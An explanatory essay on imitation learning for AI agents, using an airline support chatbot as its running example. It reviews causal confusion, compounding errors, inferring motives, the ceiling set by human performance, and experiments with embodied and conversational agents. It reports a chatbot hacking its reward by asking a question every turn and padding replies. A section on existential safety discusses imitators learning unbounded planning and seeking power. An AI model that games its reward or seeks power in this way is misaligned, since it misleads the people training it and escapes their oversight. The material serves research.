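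They also simulated a gambling machine with five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time. When the copy treated its own past pulls as if the expert had made them, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs shown. In one of those, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20. When it learned only from the payouts, and not from its own choices, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

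More logs of the same kind do not fix self-delusion, however good the model is. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that resembles DAgger, in which the agent acts and an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done at that point. How to get the same result from recordings alone was an open problem when they wrote. They add that self-delusion may have a negligible effect where the agent's observations reveal the hidden facts. For example, a passenger who pastes in a tracking message in effect gives the bot the information on the operator's screen.

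The airline could, and probably should, connect the bot to the baggage system. But extra information can also make a copy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the driver's behaviour very well but is useless on the road, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to watch for pedestrians instead.

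Similar failures occurred in experiments. De Haan and colleagues cite driving tests in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared a policy given the car's recent positions with one without them. The policy with the history better predicted held-out recordings of the expert, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and collided about twice as often (6.5 against 3.4). In their own tests, adding the previous action to the screen of the game Pong lowered both the prediction error and the score. For an airline, the equivalent of the dashboard light might be an internal note saying "refund approved", which operators enter once they have decided. A bot trained with those notes in view could learn to grant refunds only when the note is there, and then never grant any in use because it is supposed to write the note itself.

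Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then find out which subset the expert relies on. One way is to question the expert about situations where versions of the network using different inputs disagree. The other is to let those versions act and compare their scores, which again requires a reward. Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as a persistent hazard. Its examples include general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Apart from the demanding remedy of questioning the expert during training, each instance has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another.

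Learning from people's judgments does not solve this problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports the same confusion in rewards learned from pairwise preferences on three robot tasks, even with many comparisons.

### Compounding errors

Suppose a bot sends T = 20 replies in a support chat and picks a wrong one ε = 1% of the time in situations that operators reach. If mistakes didn't affect later replies, there would be εT = 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 mistakes per chat. The upper bound for cloning, which Ross and colleagues take from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, is εT² = 0.01 × 400 = 4.

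The extra factor of T comes from the worst case. An average error of 1% over 20 replies could mean that the bot gets 20% of its opening replies wrong and never errs after a good opening. If a bad opening leads to a conversation unlike anything in the logs, and every later reply is wrong too, then one chat in five contains 20 mistakes, for an average of 4 mistakes per chat. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the chat, and every reply after the first mistake is still wrong, the average is about 2.

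Training on the situations the agent itself reaches, as DAgger does, changes the bound to uεT. Here ε is the agent's error rate in those situations, and u is the largest number of mistakes that one wrong reply can add, counting itself, if an operator takes over straight afterwards. If the operator can always repair the damage, so that the wrong reply adds only one mistake, u is 1 and the bound is 0.2. If the wrong reply cancels a ticket that nobody can restore, u may be as large as T and the bound is back at 4. Live correction therefore helps most where operators can recover from the agent's mistakes.

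Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic bound gives too gloomy a picture of cloning as engineers usually do it. They analyse the logarithmic loss over whole trajectories, where earlier work had counted errors step by step. They assume that the learner uses the same policy at every step, that some setting of the policy reproduces the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The shortfall then grows in proportion to T when every step has its own reward. When the total reward has a fixed maximum, such as a single rating at the end of the chat, the bound is roughly

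R · ln|Π| / n

where R is that maximum, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded conversations. T does not appear at all. The researchers cloned experts on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and found that longer tasks were no harder to copy. Language generation mostly followed the same pattern, though less cleanly.

The airline's operators open the same chat in several ways. Foster and colleagues show that, for experts who vary like this, quadratic growth can be unavoidable when each step has its own reward. The assumption that the policy can reproduce the expert does not hold for the slow robot or the bot without a baggage screen.

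In theory, imitation errors can grow faster for robots than for chatbots. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, as forces are, even in systems that look harmless. With discrete tokens, such as pieces of text, the growth is at most polynomial. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) derives a worst-case factor of 2^H for a task of H steps, and shows that fitting the demonstrator over chunks of k actions at a time reduces it to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 20 steps and chunks of five, ignoring constants, the factor falls from about a million to 1,296.

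Real robots' errors aren't usually anything like a million times larger than their training error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a significant role with 100 demonstrations, but with more than 200, adding data made only a modest difference to the results that compounding was meant to explain. For an airline with years of chat logs, compounding is therefore probably a smaller problem than the missing baggage screen, which no amount of logs can replace.

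### Ambiguous motives

An operator apologises, offers one alternative flight and closes the chat within six minutes. A reader of the log can't tell why. The operator may think passengers like quick answers, may be following a script that requires an apology and one offer while a manager counts the minutes, or may be tired in the ninth hour of a shift.

A bot that only has to do what the operator did in the same circumstances can ignore the operator's motive. The motive matters when the designer wants the bot to handle a chat the logs don't cover, or to serve passengers as the operator would have done when fresh. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to help by inferring a reward from behaviour. But Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) already described a whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, including a reward of zero for everything,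 which makes any behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, and they offer a resolution only for problems of a particular mathematical form.

Those results concern people who act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and get a much worse result. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner, meaning whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and fatigue. A pair fits if p(R) equals the observed policy π. For any reward whatever, some planner makes the pair fit. For the airline operator, these pairs all fit perfectly:

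- The operator wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The operator wants to do exactly what the log shows at each moment, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The operator wants to avoid doing exactly what the log shows, and the planner always takes the worst action.

The usual way to rule out such silly explanations is Occam's razor, which here means choosing the explanation that the shortest computer program can describe. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the silly pairs of reward and planner are among the shortest, because each adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account of the operator's aims, habits and weaknesses needs a longer program. Even if someone found that account, reversing both the reward and the planner would give another of about the same length, in which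 the operator tries to annoy passengers but fails.

People do judge each other's motives, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't supply, and that designers will have to build such assumptions in. An airline can do some of this by reading the script, checking the shift times and asking the operators what they were trying to do. An operator's answer is itself more behaviour, so believing it is one of these assumptions. Their result is a good reason not to expect to recover motives from the logs alone, but it doesn't show that reasonable guesses about them will be wrong.

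### The operator-level ceiling

A bot that copies operators perfectly is only as good as they are. Arbital's post on apprenticeship learning notes that Abbeel and Ng's method can never perform better than the expert. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues make a similar point about cloning in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, a 2025 conference paper, with a small exception. A policy that always gives the most likely reply can leave out mistakes that operators make only occasionally. If 90% of operators' replies quote the right baggage allowance, the bot will always quote the right one. But it will also repeat any mistake that most operators make.

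Imitating people can make an easy problem harder. Taylor and colleagues suggest that for complex tasks a system might need a detailed psychological model of a person to imitate one, and that learning to do the task directly might be much simpler. For example, a program that can search every connection between two cities in a second would have to learn which three a hurried operator would think of if its goal were to imitate that operator.

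One reply, suggested by Christiano, is to improve the demonstrator by letting operators use AI systems while they demonstrate, so that the next agent copies the person and the tool together. If operators had a program that ranked every available connection, the logs would record choices that no unaided operator could have made. A bot trained on those logs could become part of the next set of tools. Christiano suspects that this could take performance far beyond human level, but calls it a big open question. It depends on people still using the tools well as the tools increasingly surpass them, and on the new agent being able to copy the result.

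Shah and colleagues change the target. They start from the theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing hard decisions settle for acceptable results and don't look for the best ones. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be content not to have crashed. The imitator should therefore produce something the novice would accept, and it can guarantee that by doing at least as well on everything the novice might care about. For each cost k, such as distance from the landing pad or speed of rotation, the shortfall is

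max(0, αₖ · (imitator's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

where αₖ sets how large a margin of improvement the imitator must achieve. If the shortfalls add up to zero, the demonstrator should accept the result however they weigh the costs against each other.

Suppose an operator took 8 minutes over a chat and asked 2 unnecessary questions. With each α at 1, a bot that takes 5 minutes and asks none has a total shortfall of zero. A bot that takes 5 minutes but asks 3 has a shortfall of 2. Its speed doesn't offset the extra question, because an operator who hates unnecessary questions might prefer the slower chat. In the researchers' experiments, this method produced behaviour that met the guarantee much more often than existing imitation methods, and its scores on the true reward were competitive.

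The designer no longer has to weigh the costs but still has to list them. If the list contains only minutes and unnecessary questions, a bot that ends the chat immediately scores very well. The guarantee also concerns what the demonstrator would accept, and in a support chat the demonstrator is the operator, not the passenger whose satisfaction matters. Letting passengers judge the bot is a more direct way to surpass the operators, and agents in DeepMind's virtual playroom surpassed human level after training on human feedback.

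### The safety case for copying

Limiting what an agent can achieve may also limit the harm it can do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An agent that gained such control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation and easy to tell from a person.

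Among the arguments Cohen and Hutter answer is one from Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Krueger argues that because human decisions come from planning, a good imitator will probably learn to plan, and may learn a slightly wrong version. For instance, if people plan only so far ahead, the copy might plan without that limit and start seeking power to reach distant goals. Krueger was very unsure how much this mattered, and allowed that small mistakes in the copy might be harmless. Cohen and Hutter reply that planning without limits would look nothing like the human behaviour in the data, and that training will tend to make any small change that helps the model predict people better.

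Their reply is persuasive for an imitator that is already very good, as they assume, but weaker for the imitators Christiano worried about. He grants that the great attraction of a copycat is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". But he says designers lose that guarantee once the machine can't match the person, and shouldn't want it, because the robot ought to stack the blocks slowly even though the person wouldn't. The data also include nobody who suddenly gained the power to take over the world, so predicting what a faithful copy would do with that power is partly guesswork.

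The safety case also applies only to pure imitation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that a KL penalty towards a model that predicts what a trusted person would do does not reliably restrain an agent that maximises a reward. An airline that adds a reward to make its bot outperform its operators therefore can't assume that the penalty will keep the bot as safe as they are.

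## Training experiments with agents that move and talk

Between 2020 and 2022, the DeepMind group tested both stages of its earlier proposal, which was to copy people first and use their judgments later. Its agents control a simple robot in a virtual home with toys and furniture, and can type messages. One player, called the setter, gives an instruction or asks a question, and the other, the solver, carries it out or answers. The setter corresponds to the airline's passenger, and the human solver is the operator the agent copies.

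### Cloning and a discriminator

For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the group recorded 610,608 episodes of people playing together, about two years of play. One player, the setter, saw a general prompt, such as to ask the other player, the solver, to lift something. The setter then looked round the room and typed a specific request. Setters turned 24 basic prompts into 320,144 different instructions. In one episode, a setter who was looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver found a blue keyboard there and lifted it. The researchers counted this as a success because the keyboard fitted the request, but a program that rewarded only lifting the aeroplane would have counted it as a failure.

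The simplest agent learned from these recordings by behavioural cloning alone. The second was also trained with two auxiliary losses, which are extra tasks to improve the network's perception. It had to tell whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode, and identify which coloured objects were in view. A third agent also practised in the simulator, where a discriminator rewarded it for reaching situations that looked like those in the human recordings. A copy of the agent acted as setter during this practice, but at first it gave impossible instructions. The final agent therefore spent half its practice with replayed recordings of human setters.

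Human raters watched videos of each agent and marked every episode as a success or a failure.

| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20% |
| Cloning and auxiliary losses | 37% |
| The same, with a discriminator | 47% |
| The same, with replayed human setters | 57% |
| People | over 90% |

When people gave the instructions live, the best agent succeeded 59% of the time.

The auxiliary losses added 17 percentage points, compared with 10 for the discriminator. Much of the cloned agent's difficulty was probably in connecting words with what it saw, and a different measure of its distance from human behaviour would not have fixed that by itself.

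In the Playroom, the group's virtual home, a discriminator was also of little use without cloning, because it could only improve behaviour that was already roughly human. In a smaller experiment, the agent had to put a named object on a bed. With a discriminator and auxiliary losses but no cloning, it never improved on its random starting behaviour. With cloning alone it did slightly better, though it seemed to pick up objects at random and put them on the bed. Combining all three worked best. Ho and Ermon's adversarial method had succeeded on simulated control tasks without cloning, but their discriminator did not have to process video and language.

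### Predicting people and helping them

The agents with a discriminator were worse than the cloned agents at predicting what people would do next in recordings kept out of training, but raters judged them more successful. The measure that cloning minimises therefore ranked these agents in the opposite order from the raters.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by the same team, compared several quick measures with the judgments of people who had interacted with the agents live. A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure ranks the agents in the same order as those people did, and 0 means no relation between the two rankings.

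| Measure | Rank correlation with live judgments |
|---|---|
| Predicting human actions | 0.46 |
| Success on scripted tests | 0.64 |
| Raters' verdicts on recorded scenarios | 0.81 |

For the last measure, the team replayed the start of a human episode, let the agent take over at a chosen moment, and asked raters whether it succeeded. This took less than a sixth of the human time that live testing did.

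Action prediction did badly partly because it gives every moment equal weight. An agent gets as much credit for predicting that a person will do nothing as for predicting that the person will grasp the right object, and doing nothing is far more common. In an airline chat, the same scoring would give "thanks for waiting" as much weight as the reply that offers the right flight. The better agents also had similar prediction scores, so the scores were mainly useful for spotting bad agents.

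Live judgments are also flawed, because people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which probably made those agents look better than they were. Similarly, the success rate of an airline's bot could rise without any improvement in the bot if passengers learned to ask it only simple questions.

### A larger imitation agent

The team's next agent relied on imitation without a discriminator. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) used 2.94 years of new recordings, made in a house with several rooms. Each episode lasted five minutes instead of two. The team kept cloning and the exercise of matching images to instructions. They dropped the exercise about objects in view because it used information from inside the simulator that a real robot wouldn't have.

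The agent also chose eight consecutive sets of movements at a time, like the action chunks that in theory limit compounding errors. This improved its performance significantly, though the team weren't sure why. One of their guesses was that successive images differ more when the agent looks less often, which makes learning easier.

With live users, the agent succeeded a little over 70% of the time, which was 75% of the rate for human solvers. The users were cooperative and did not look for failures. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) report in *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* that the agent also tidied rooms and asked clarifying questions about ambiguous instructions, neither of which they had planned.

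This was better than the previous year's 59%, but the rooms, the recordings and the network had changed, so the comparison can't show whether a discriminator would still have helped. Within the 2021 study, larger networks and more recordings both raised the success rate. The success rate was lower when training stopped at the point where the agent best predicted unseen human behaviour.

After its general training, the agent needed few examples to learn something new. It learned to clear a table or shelf, a command absent from the original recordings, from about an hour of demonstrations. It learned to deal with a new object, a drum, from less than 12 hours of them. An airline might hope to need similarly few examples when it introduces a new kind of ticket, although nobody tested this on support chats.

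### Adding people's judgments

By 2022 the agents succeeded often enough for human feedback to be informative, the condition the group had set in its original argument. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters watched recorded episodes and marked the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the setter had asked the solver to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, a rater might give a positive mark when the solver picked up the roll and a negative one when it dropped it on the floor. Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes.

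The team did not ask raters which of two episodes was better. Two five-minute episodes, with different rooms and different requests, are hard to compare. They compared moments within one episode instead. A reward model gives each moment t a value U(t), based on everything up to then. If a later moment t₂ follows an earlier one t₁ with only positive marks between them, training increases

P(t₂ better than t₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(t₂) − U(t₁)))

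If the marks between the two moments are all negative, training pushes the two values the other way. If U is 0 before the agent picks up the tissue roll and 1.5 afterwards, the model gives an 82% chance that the later moment is better.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in U. Over an episode, these changes add up to the last value of U minus the first, so an agent that picks up the roll and then drops it will tend to earn a net reward close to zero.

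The feedback-trained agent started as a copy of a cloned agent, and during reinforcement learning it kept training on human recordings alongside the reward. The reward model also started from a cloned agent, and it worked better when trained to predict human actions as well as raters' marks. The team used a small KL penalty to keep the agent close to its cloned starting point, but found they needed this only for the decision about when to speak.

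With live users, the feedback-trained agent succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the human rate. The paper describes the rate for its cloning-only agent as significantly lower, but shows it only in a plot. As a rough comparison, the 2021 agent, which used the same cloning recipe, succeeded just over 70% of the time. The feedback-trained agent also finished tasks sooner.

To test whether any clear goal would have helped the agent as much as one that came from people, the team trained another agent on hand-written rewards for six scripted tasks, such as lifting a named object or counting objects. It did well on those tasks but badly when raters judged it on 162 scenarios based on requests that people had made up to challenge an agent. The programmer's definition of success was evidently too narrow to cover what people asked for. The airline would run the same risk if it rewarded its bot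 for handling six common kinds of request and then opened the chat to everyone.

The cloned agent's size does not seem to explain the gap, because a cloned agent with 165 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, did worse in those scenarios than the feedback-trained agent with 71 million. Further cloning on the same recordings also did not close the gap. On a test of placing one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding feedback roughly doubled its success rate.

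These comparisons are good evidence that the raters' marks added something that cloning the existing recordings did not. They don't show whether the raters' time was better spent marking than recording more demonstrations. The 2021 study suggested that more recordings would keep helping, so an airline with a fixed budget for operators' time can't tell from these results which use of that time is better.

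### Passing the average player

The team repeated the cycle of feedback and training on one task, building towers. People asked an agent to build towers of particular objects in particular places, and raters marked the results. The team then trained a new agent, let people try it, collected more marks and trained again. The two rounds used about 55,000 and 66,000 episodes. The success rates in Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) come from raters' verdicts on recorded scenarios.

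| Tower builder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 28% |
| After one round of feedback | 57% |
| After two rounds | 72% |
| People | 61% |

An agent can surpass the people it copied if their judgments also guide its training, because a person who builds clumsy towers may still be able to tell a good tower from a bad one. Google DeepMind explains that imitation treats each moment as equally important, while reinforcement learning can concentrate on the movements and decisions that matter.

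However, the people in this comparison were not expert tower builders. In the team's earlier set of recorded scenarios, the average participant succeeded about 73% of the time, while skilled players came close to 100%. Some participants handled the controls badly, and some raters failed people for minor faults. Beating the average participant is easier than beating a good operator, and an airline would normally want to copy a good operator.

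Feedback improved the agents' movement much more than their language, which matters for the airline because its bot only talks. The way the agents practised may be part of the reason. The team usually replayed a human setter from a recording while the agent acted freely, so if the agent asked which of two balls to move, nobody could answer. They also tried an artificial setter trained by cloning. Agents trained with it did as well with live users as those trained on replays, but worse in the difficult recorded scenarios.

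The team also warned that feedback of this kind could make an agent short-sighted, because raters find it easier to judge what has just happened than its consequences. An agent might avoid a step that raters usually mark as a mistake even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For instance, a support bot might learn not to cancel bookings, although some passengers can only get a better flight if it cancels their current one.

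### Task success and style

The rating criteria were mostly about getting the task done. A positive mark meant that the solver had completed the instruction, come closer to completing it or asked a relevant clarifying question. A negative mark meant that it had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant, such as wandering into the wrong room or knocking over other objects. The criteria did not include whether the agent was pleasant, moved gracefully or seemed natural.

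In the live tests of 2022, the setters themselves reported whether each interaction had succeeded. Success is part of satisfaction, because somebody whose request fails is unlikely to be pleased. But the setters had invented their requests for the experiment, and a yes-or-no answer about success doesn't show whether the solver was pleasant, merely adequate, or even rude and confusing to deal with.

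Even so, the experiments are good evidence for imitation as a starting point. Agents that began by imitating people became useful enough for people to judge, and training on those judgments then improved them. The experiments are much weaker evidence that making an agent more human-like improves it. The 2022 agent improved because the team rewarded progress on people's requests, and nobody measured whether it also became harder to distinguish from a person.

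Imitation also leaves open which human habits the agent should keep. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, studied this in the video game *Bleeding Edge*, where players start on an island and leave it by one of three launch pads. They trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. It reached a pad 56% of the time and, like the human players, used all three, with a preference for the middle one. Further training on 300 selected successes, 100 for each pad, raised its success rate to 89%, but it still used all three. They then used a reward model to train it to go consistently to a single chosen pad.

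This simple example separates two uses of human data. From the recordings, the agent learned to cross the island, which an agent acting at random never managed. From the preferences, it learned which of several competent human habits the designer wanted. An airline whose bot had learned both brisk and chatty service could likewise use preferences to choose between them. However, Jelley and colleagues generated their preferences with a program rather than asking players. The program could always detect which pad the agent had reached, whereas two passengers may well disagree about which chat was friendlier.

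### Human movement as a style reward

Robot designers often want a human manner together with a result that people never demonstrated. Adversarial Motion Priors, a method that Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021 for simulated characters, uses one reward for each:

reward = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style

The engineer writes the task reward, such as a reward for walking to a target. The style reward comes from a discriminator that learns to tell the character's movements from motion-capture recordings of a real performer. The discriminator's input is short transitions from one pose to the next, so the character can combine recorded movements in a new order to reach a new target. The weights on the two rewards set how much task success the character should give up for style.

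This avoids some of the trouble with the block-stacking robot, because imitation no longer has to define both success and style. But the style reward still measures only how closely the movement resembles the recordings, as scored by a discriminator. Finding out whether the movement seems natural requires asking people, and recent studies that did so for robot movement have been small.

*PAMoR* (2026) generated emotional movements for the G1 humanoid robot, and twelve raters ranked the three most likely emotions from a list of eight. The accuracy of their first choice ranged from 21% for "relaxed" to 49% for "excited", compared with 12.5% for guessing. The paper reports that this is nearly as accurate as people are at reading emotions from the bodies of human actors. The raters also scored naturalness, and all three methods in the study averaged close to 3 out of 5 or higher.

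The paper concludes from these scores that controlling the emotion did not make the movements seem less human-like, treating naturalness and human-likeness as the same thing. The scores are also weak evidence of whether a movement conveys its intended meaning. One comparison method averaged 3.25 for naturalness, although raters' first choice matched the intended emotion only 20% of the time.

*Humanoid Factors* (2026) proposes a more practical standard for robots that work near people. It argues that how a humanoid moves matters as much as whether it succeeds, because a person about to take an object from it needs to anticipate what it will do. Movement is "legible" if an observer can work out the robot's goal, timing and level of commitment from it alone. People learn what to expect from dealing with other people, which is a reason to copy human timing. But the aim is for the person to know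 when to reach out, and seeming human is at most a means to that.

When asked, people seem to like some human-likeness in a robot. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), a robot learned to write letters from human examples, and 21 people then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Preference for human-like behaviour averaged 3.76, willingness to collaborate 3.43 and trust 3.24. The participants said that stroke position (3.71) and stroke order (3.57) had influenced their judgments of human-likeness more than speed had (2.81).

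These opinions are only mildly favourable and come from a small group. People who agree that they prefer human-like behaviour in general might not choose the more human-like of two robots. The lower score for trust is also a reason to treat liking and trust as separate qualities, since someone may enjoy watching a robot write like a person but not trust it with a knife.

### A robot trained on its operator's commands

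Knox proposed recording a puppeteer and then learning a model of the puppeteer. *Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation* (Christen, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely similar approach at Disney Research. An expert operator used a gamepad to control a two-legged robot 66 centimetres tall, making it interact with two people, one after the other, in five moods. When shy, for example, the robot approached carefully and mostly looked at the ground. The recordings came to about 37 minutes.

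The researchers copied the operator for much the same reasons as the airline, and added that hand-written rules might need rewriting for every robot. Their model predicts what the operator would do with the gamepad, not how each joint should move. One part of the network predicts joystick positions by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in eight steps. Another part, a classifier, predicts button presses, which trigger ready-made actions, such as a dance, or switch the robot between standing and walking. An existing control program turns these commands into movement.

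This division makes the copying problem much smaller because the robot can already walk and keep its balance, so 37 minutes of recordings only have to teach it when to approach, retreat or dance. The existing program also preserves the robot's style of movement and its safety limits. The model outputs gamepad commands, so the researchers could use it on a humanoid robot with the same controls without further training. An airline could similarly have its bot choose among tested booking operations and leave the booking software to carry them out.

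Twenty people then met the robot. Christen and colleagues report that the participants struggled to tell whether it was acting by itself or under the operator's control, and could recognise its moods. Less than an hour of recordings was therefore enough for the copy to resemble the operator in simple interactions.

The test favoured the model in one respect, because following someone around a room seldom depends on their facial expressions or speech. The operator could see the whole person, while the model received only the person's position and orientation, which cameras tracked from markers on a hat. If the right response depended on a frown or a spoken request, the model would lack the information it needed, just as the airline's bot does without the baggage screen.

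People can also recognise a robot's mood without welcoming it. In the angry mood, the robot ignores people, shakes its head and walks away when they approach. Visitors to a theme park might find this funny and in character. If a robot at an airline's help desk did the same, passengers would recognise the mood just as easily but wouldn't get help rebooking their flights.

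## Training experiments with conversation systems

The Playroom experiments are weak evidence about bots that only talk, but researchers have also run experiments on conversation systems, some of them much earlier. They compared a system trained by imitation with one trained on another signal, such as users' ratings or success at the task.

### Copying wizards

Rieser and Lemon (2008), in *Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data*, ran the most direct test of copying operators, which is also one of the oldest. They wanted to build a music player that drivers could talk to. Six people took turns as the wizard, a hidden operator standing in for the system, while 21 users drove in a simulator and asked for songs. The wizard decided when to stop asking questions and present the search results, and whether to have them read aloud or shown on a screen.

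The wizards weren't especially good at this. When a driver asked for Madonna, one wizard announced 1,711 items and displayed the list. Others asked questions for too long. Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, add that the wizards had only 45 minutes of training, and that users became slightly less satisfied with them as the wizards gained experience.

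The researchers built two systems from these recordings. The first copied the average wizard. Its classifier predicted with about 95% accuracy whether wizards would use voice or the screen. The rule it used was to read out up to three results and show any longer list on the screen, however long. No classifier could predict when the wizards would present results, so the system presented them at random, 48% of the time.

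The second system was trained by reinforcement learning in about 20,000 conversations with simulated users modelled on the recordings. Its reward used a formula fitted to users' ratings of how easy the task was, following the PARADISE method. A separate curve, also fitted to ratings, gave the highest score to a screen with about 15 items. Then 17 new users tried both systems, in 204 conversations.

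| | Copy of the wizards | Trained on predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| System turns per conversation | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Items shown on screen | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Task was easy (out of 7) | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Good timing (out of 7) | 4.42 | 5.36 |
| Would use it in future (out of 7) | 3.86 | 4.68 |

Users rated the copy about as highly as the earlier users had rated the wizards, and they rated the second system significantly higher than either. Both systems came from the same small set of recordings, but the second did better because it also used the questionnaires, which recorded what users thought of the wizards' choices.

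The reward formula explained only about 12% of the variation in the original ratings. It still steered the system away from the wizards' worst habits, which may require only a rough measure of satisfaction.

However, the copy was easy to beat because it averaged six beginners who differed significantly in how often they used the screen. The best-rated wizards also varied their behaviour most from session to session, which led Rieser and Lemon to conclude that good presentation depends on the context. Averaging the wizards loses this dependence on context. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* notes that nobody expects wizards to follow the best strategy, and that one wizard may try several to find out which work. An airline with experienced operators would have better behaviour to copy. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a formula fitted to ratings would beat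 a faithful copy of an expert.

### Human-likeness as the reward

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, applied adversarial imitation to open-ended chat. They based their method on the Turing test, with a discriminator in place of the human judge. The trained system gave better replies than earlier systems on several measures, but one of these was success in fooling an adversary, so part of the improvement was in the skill it had been trained on.

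A discriminator trained only on weak imitations may be easy to fool. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) proposes to fix this by training generators to attack the discriminators while training the discriminators to withstand the attacks.

In *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot without an opponent. At each turn of a recorded chat, the chatbot chose from 20 sentences. It earned +1 for the reply the person had actually given and −1 for a sentence taken at random from another chat. They called this a human-likeness reward, but because people had written all 20 sentences, the chatbot could earn it only by picking the reply that fitted, not by sounding human. The reward is therefore closer to appropriateness, the wider meaning of naturalness.

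Fifteen judges rated 500 dialogues for fluency, engagingness and consistency. A model's predictions of the reward correlated with each of these ratings at 0.90 or higher. These correlations are impressive, but the dialogues ranged from real human replies to replies picked at random, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. The result doesn't show whether the reward could distinguish between two competent chatbots.

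The chatbots learned the reward much better than they learned to converse. The best system combined 100 chatbots, each trained on a group of similar dialogues. On new dialogues it picked the person's real reply 32% of the time, compared with 8% for a single chatbot trained on everything and about 5% for random choice. The chatbots did far worse on new dialogues than on those they had trained on. Cuayáhuitl, Choi and colleagues (2019) report the same drop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots Using Clustered Actions and Human-Likeness Rewards*. They also found the reward reasonable for training only when the model was given more than ten sentences of the conversation. An airline that scored its bot's replies one at a time would probably miss much of what makes them fit the conversation.

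### Signs of enjoyment and success at the task

Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on signs of users' enjoyment and also rewarded them for laughter, longer messages from the user and asking questions. They trained some with the KL penalty and some without it.

Without the penalty, a chatbot hacked its reward by asking a question every turn and using all 30 of the tokens it was allowed, with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots wrote more realistic sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Crowd workers rated their quality between 2.3 and 2.6 out of 7, compared with about 1.9 without the penalty.

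Imitation accounted for much of the chatbots' performance. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues compare their chatbots with the imitation model they started from. The reward increased the signs of enjoyment but not the quality ratings. One version drew the most enjoyment from users in its best conversations, but another was rated higher for quality. They concluded that the signs were "not a perfect proxy for human judgments of quality".

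They also trained chatbots that each learned from a single sign. The one trained on positive sentiment got the highest quality rating, 2.47, and the one trained on laughter got one of the lowest, 1.96, although the margins of error overlap. Users rarely laughed, so an airline's bot rewarded for laughter would have very little to learn from. Users could also press buttons to vote for or against individual replies, but they did so too rarely to provide a good training signal.

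Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, rewarded progress on the task. They trained a booking system and a simulated user to imitate about 10,000 human conversations on topics such as hotels, restaurants and trains, then had the two talk to each other and improved both with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the system for asking for something new, finding a suitable place or answering correctly, and the simulated user for giving new information, asking a new question or answering the system. Both lost points for repetition.

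Fourteen judges then compared dialogues from before and after the reinforcement learning, 400 in all.

| Judges' question | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Which system completes the task better? | 26% | 74% |
| Which user is more like a real person? | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| Which dialogue is more natural, fluent and efficient? | 21% | 79% |

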